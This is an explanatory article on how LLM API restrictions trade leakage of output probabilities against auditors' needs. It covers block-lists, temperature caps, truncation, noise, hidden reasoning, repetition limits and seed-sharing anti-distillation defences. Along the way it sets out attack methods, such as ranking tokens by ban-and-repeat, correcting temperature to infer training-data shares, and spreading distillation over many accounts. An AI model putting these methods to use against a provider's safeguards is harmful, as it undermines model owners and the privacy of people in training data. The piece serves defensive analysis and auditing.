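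A block-list lets callers ban tokens but not boost them, which stops the exact methods but still helps a caller who samples. In the toy model, the caller can compare "blue" with "clear", ban "blue" and compare "clear" with "falling", then ban "clear" as well and compare "falling" with "seven". The gaps are 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 10. If the caller divides the draws efficiently, this takes about 41,000 draws instead of 2.5 million. In a real vocabulary, hundreds of tokens may rank above one with a gap of 10, so limiting the block-list to a few tokens would make this method much less useful.

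A block-list also leaks information at T = 0. The caller can ban each token the model returns and repeat the request, which reveals the tokens in order from most to least probable.

### Temperature caps

Capping the temperature at 2 does little to protect rare tokens, because the best temperature for measuring them is usually below 2. Lowering the cap to 1 helps more. Measuring "seven" takes about seven times as many draws at T = 1 as at T = 2, though the increase would be smaller with logits like those of real models. The number of draws needed for "clear" stays the same.

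Fixing the temperature also prevents auditors from using low temperatures, which they need to detect small updates cheaply with border inputs. A provider that has removed logit bias could instead allow any temperature from 0 to 1. Low temperatures reveal very little about rare tokens, so this would preserve change detection while adding almost no leakage.

A service that always runs at T = 0 reveals only the top token for each prompt, apart from occasional switches between nearly tied tokens. Fixing the temperature at 0 is the most effective temperature limit, but users can no longer rely on resampling a prompt to get a different answer.

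### Truncation

If the API samples from only the two most likely tokens (k = 2), "seven" never appears, and the caller learns only that its gap is at least 2, however many samples they draw. Truncation doesn't change the ratio of "blue" to "clear", so it hides unlikely tokens but leaves the likely ones as easy to measure as before.

Restricting sampling to the k most likely tokens reduces the leakage only if the provider sets k. A caller who can set k can exclude the tail while raising the temperature, which makes the rarer tokens among those k easier to measure.

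With top-p sampling, a higher temperature can bring back excluded tokens if the service applies the temperature before the cutoff. A provider can keep those tokens hidden by selecting the surviving tokens at T = 1 and only then applying the caller's temperature.

Most users lose little from moderate truncation, since the removed tokens are usually poor continuations. Truncation also blocks any harmful answer that depends on a removed token. Researchers studying the model lose more, because they can no longer distinguish an unlikely token from an almost impossible one.

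### Temperature and the contents of the training data

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested temperature as a defence against property inference, in which an attacker estimates an overall statistic about the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations with a controlled share of female patients. The attacker starts a conversation with a line such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many continuations, and uses another model to label the patient's sex in each. The share labelled female is the estimate. In the main experiments, 500 samples brought the average error below 2 percentage points.

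The researchers then changed the temperature and recorded the attack's average estimates.

| True share | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.355 | 0.415 | 0.459 |
| 0.50 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.566 |
| 0.70 | 0.869 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.687 |

At T = 0.5 the model favours the majority more strongly, and at T = 1.5 the shares of the two sexes become more equal. Most of the errors grow, but the estimate for a true share of 0.70 is almost as good at T = 3.5 as at T = 1. This small experiment also has other sources of error, since at T = 1 the estimate for a true share of 0.30 was 5.5 points too high, compared with an average error of 0.6 points for the same model and share in the main results.

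Huang and colleagues warn that the defence may fail if the attacker knows the temperature. If one token decided the patient's sex, the attacker could convert a share s measured at temperature T to its value at T = 1:

s^T / (s^T + (1−s)^T)

The correction changes 0.200 at T = 0.5 to 0.333, and 0.415 at T = 1.5 to 0.374. Both are close to the 0.355 that the researchers measured at T = 1. For all three true shares, the corrected estimates from T = 0.5 and T = 1.5 are within 0.05 of the T = 1 result.

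The formula isn't exact, because many tokens can affect the patient's sex. At T = 3.5 it fails badly, converting a sampled share of 0.687 into an estimate of 0.94. An attacker with similar data could instead fine-tune several models on datasets with known shares, sample them at the same temperature, and see which one comes closest to the hosted model's result. If callers can set the temperature, the attacker can choose T = 1.

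### Hidden reasoning and prefill

If a model always reasons before answering, every draw costs more. At 3,000 reasoning tokens per draw and $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 one-token answers cost about $30 instead of one cent. This is a serious obstacle for someone who needs millions of draws, but not for someone interested in a few prompts.

Hiding the model's reasoning also conceals the logits behind an answer, because the answer counts from repeated sampling average over many different reasoning passages. However, honest users then pay for reasoning they can't read and have less evidence about why the model answered as it did.

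Without prefill, a caller can't estimate the probability of a text token by token, which can raise the number of draws several hundredfold even for a short passage. This affects both privacy attackers and developers who suspect that someone has copied their model. The caller can put the start of the text in the prompt and ask the model to continue, but this may give a different distribution than prefill would. Developers who use the API also lose a simple way to control the format of an answer.

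### Adding noise

Noise that changes with every request mostly averages out. If a provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reported logprob, averaging 100 responses reduces the error to 0.01. Noise added to the logits before sampling leaves a small bias. If two tokens' logits differ by 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in that difference makes it appear to be 1.91. A caller who knows the size of the noise can correct for the bias.

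A provider can instead calculate the noise from the prompt and a secret key, so that repeated requests get the same noise. Averaging those requests then doesn't remove the noise, but every user gets the altered model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each logit typically changes the gap between two logits by about 0.7, which doubles or halves the odds between those tokens. If many paraphrases of the prompt have similar true logits, the caller may still be able to average over them, since each has different noise.

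If the provider adds fixed noise only to the reported logprobs, the noise doesn't affect the generated text, so a caller can ignore the logprobs and estimate the probabilities by counting sampled tokens.

Noise works better for hiding fine details, such as a model's hidden width, because much smaller changes are enough. A provider can also add extra dimensions filled with random noise to the final layer. This can make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 while barely affecting its predictions. However, someone can still estimate the model's output probabilities by sampling repeatedly and counting tokens.

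### Limits on repetition and the problem of many accounts

Limiting the number of completions per request slows large experiments. At 1,000 requests per minute, the 53 million draws needed for the toy model's whole vocabulary take about seven hours with 128 completions per request and 37 days with one. A caller who needs only 1,000 draws waits one minute even with one completion per request. Allowing only one completion also inconveniences developers who generate several answers and choose the best or most common one.

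A direct limit on repeated prompts reduces the leakage more. If the limit is 100 draws, the estimate for an answer with probability 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and the caller can reduce that error only by getting around the limit. Small changes to the prompt may be enough, but they can also change the distribution. The limit doesn't affect studies that take one draw from each of many prompts.

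Providers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of one-token requests with the same prompt. These are easy to spot in a single account, but an attacker can divide the work among many accounts. The distillation campaigns that Toner described in her testimony averaged only about 670 interactions per account. Auditors who monitor a model for changes also produce the same pattern, on a smaller scale.

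Providers have some tools for tracing users behind a shared account. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable identifier for each of their users to help it detect policy violations. Anthropic introduced user profiles in October 2026 for companies that resell access or run platforms, so that it can restrict one end customer instead of the whole organisation. Neither tool stops someone from opening many accounts under different names.

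### Sharing random numbers across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a defence designed for attackers with many accounts. The provider leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how it generates the random numbers used for sampling:

1. It sorts prompts with similar meanings into the same group.
2. For each account, it counts how many prompts from that group the account has sent.
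3. It combines the group and the count to get a seed, then uses a secret key to turn the seed into random numbers.

When an account repeats a prompt, the count changes, so the model samples the second answer with new random numbers. Two accounts that each send that prompt as their first from the group get the same random numbers and therefore the same answer.

Each account, viewed alone, receives independent samples from the model's normal distribution, as long as the generated numbers behave like truly random ones. A user with one account therefore can't notice a difference, but a distiller who combines answers from several accounts gets many duplicates or near-duplicates.

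The researchers also prove how this affects a bound on the student's generalization gap, the difference between its average error on the training data and on new data. Suppose the distiller has K accounts and takes T samples with each. In the simplest case, where the model generates without a prompt, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, instead of 1/√(KT) as it would with independent samples. With 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times larger.

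For a model that responds to prompts, the theorem guarantees a benefit only if the distiller has many more accounts than groups of prompts. The language experiments had 7,500 to 20,000 groups and only ten versions of each prompt, so the guarantee does not cover them, and any evidence of a benefit has to come from their results.

In those experiments, Qwen3.5-397B was the teacher. Prompts in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect grouping. The table gives the students' scores in percent.

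| Test and student | Before training | Independent samples | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of their improvement. (For GSM8K, the paper's text gives smaller improvements than its own table, 11.2 and 35.1 points instead of 19.1 and 36.4. The scores here are from the table.)

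The image experiments suggest that the defence depends heavily on how accurately the provider groups requests and how much of the noise variance is shared. With full sharing and perfect grouping, a student's Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, rose from 8.50 to 29.8. It rose only to 9.20 when 70% of the noise variance was shared and the provider grouped 70% of requests correctly.

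This method removes the advantage of using several accounts, but someone can still estimate a distribution by taking all the draws from one account. If ten accounts each take 100 draws after the prompt "The sky is", they all receive the same 100 answers, so the standard error for "blue" is 0.033 instead of the 0.010 expected from 1,000 independent draws. A single account that takes 1,000 draws still gets a standard error of 0.010.

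Shared random numbers would work better alongside a limit on repeated prompts. If each account could send only 100 prompts from a group, every account would receive answers based on the same 100 seeds. An attacker would then need to find wordings that fall into different groups. The researchers acknowledge that a distiller might do this or keep similar prompts within one account. They also note that honest evaluators who use many accounts would get less varied answers, and recommend giving them separate access without the defence.

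### What providers currently restrict

Anthropic rejects non-default temperature, top-p and top-k settings on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. According to its October 2026 notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, these settings and prefill can cause an error. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, always reason before answering, do not accept prefill, and never return their raw reasoning. In August, Anthropic removed the three sampling settings from the main functions of its Python library.

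The release notes give no reason for the sampling limits, so we can only guess whether they are a security measure. Anthropic is clearer about its "reasoning_extraction" refusals, which it uses to block requests under its terms against reverse engineering or duplicating model outputs. Since September it has charged for these refusals even when they arrive before any output.

OpenAI's API reference still lists temperatures from 0 to 2, up to 128 completions and up to 20 logprobs per token, with a warning that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprob settings unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't use these settings on the last two.

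OpenAI's *Changelog* also says that GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperatures, top-p or logprobs. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, mentions no change to these settings. Neither document gives a security reason for the limits.

An assessor should test each model as well as read its documentation. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when asked for two or more. A later reply reported that GPT-5.4 now accepted requests for 20. Another developer said that OpenAI had previously rejected any top-p value other than 0.98 on some models. At T = 1, that setting would hide both "falling" and "seven" in the toy model.

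Outside these two companies, logprobs were widely available in 2025. Li and Wang checked 14 providers, including hosts of open-weight models, and found that all but one returned token probabilities or planned to. But Chauvin and colleagues checked individual endpoints on OpenRouter that year and found that only 23% of the reachable ones returned logprobs. The results aren't directly comparable, since Li and Wang counted companies and included their plans.

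API restrictions protect much less when the model's weights are public, because anyone can download the model and read its logits directly. The host can then hide only what it has added, such as a private system prompt or its own fine-tuning.

### Why sampling always leaks some information

Let q be the distribution of answers that a service actually returns for a prompt, after every setting, hidden instruction and reasoning passage. A caller can estimate q if three conditions hold:

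1. The service returns a random sample from q.
2. Repeated requests return independent samples.
3. q stays the same while the caller collects them.

The share of N draws that give a particular answer then has a standard error of at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.005 for 10,000 draws. This follows from the three conditions alone, so restrictions that leave all three in place can raise the price of draws, but more draws will still improve the estimate.

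A provider can break each condition, but only by changing the product. It could always return the most likely answer, but users would lose variety. It could store one answer and return it whenever the same prompt arrives. Repeating the prompt would then reveal nothing new, though a caller may be able to avoid the stored answer by changing a word. It could also keep altering the model's probabilities, so that the counts give an average over the period, but customers would get a less consistent service.

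Lossless anti-distillation sampling keeps all three conditions for each account. Each account still receives independent samples from the model's usual output distribution, so honest users can't detect the defence, but someone can use those same samples to estimate q.

The distribution q can still differ from the model's own next-token distribution. Truncation removes the tail, fixed noise changes the gaps between logits, and hidden reasoning mixes many distributions. Users can't undo truncation or fixed noise by drawing more samples unless they have outside information, and they can't recover the logits for each reasoning passage from answer counts alone. To hide parts of the model's distribution, a provider must therefore give users samples from a different one.

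The estimate's precision improves slowly with the number of draws, N, which also offers some protection. Each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many draws, so high-precision attacks, such as finding a model's hidden width, quickly become impractical. An estimate to within a few percentage points still takes relatively few draws.

### What auditors lose

Many of these restrictions hinder auditors more than competitors, because auditors often need the probabilities themselves. Judging by Nie and colleagues' experiment, a competitor that wants to copy a model mostly needs good written answers, which every API still provides.

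An auditor checking calibration, for example, can use logprobs to measure a model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 1,000 requests. Sampling each question 100 times takes 100,000 requests. Mandatory reasoning makes each request more expensive, but logprobs for the final answer would not be enough then either, because they depend on the reasoning passage.

These restrictions also make it harder to track changes to a hosted model. The cheapest method needs logprobs, and the best text-only method needs a low temperature. If an API offers neither, the auditor has to use less sensitive tests or pay for far more samples. Researchers who forecast rare harmful behaviour also need very small probabilities, which are impractical to measure by sampling.

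There is still a good case for some limits. Combining logit bias with logprobs lets outsiders cheaply extract part of a model's final layer, and few auditors need exact logits for the whole vocabulary. Without logit bias, logprobs for a few likely tokens mostly save the caller from taking about a thousand draws per prompt, so removing them does little to protect a single prompt. Removing them gives more protection against attacks on long texts or large collections, where the caller would need the extra draws at every token.

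A provider worried about those attacks could reserve logprobs and low temperatures for approved researchers. Anthropic mentions its existing External Researcher Access Program as a way to keep using retired models such as Claude Opus 4.1. A similar program for current models would let auditors measure probabilities directly while the public API stayed more restricted.
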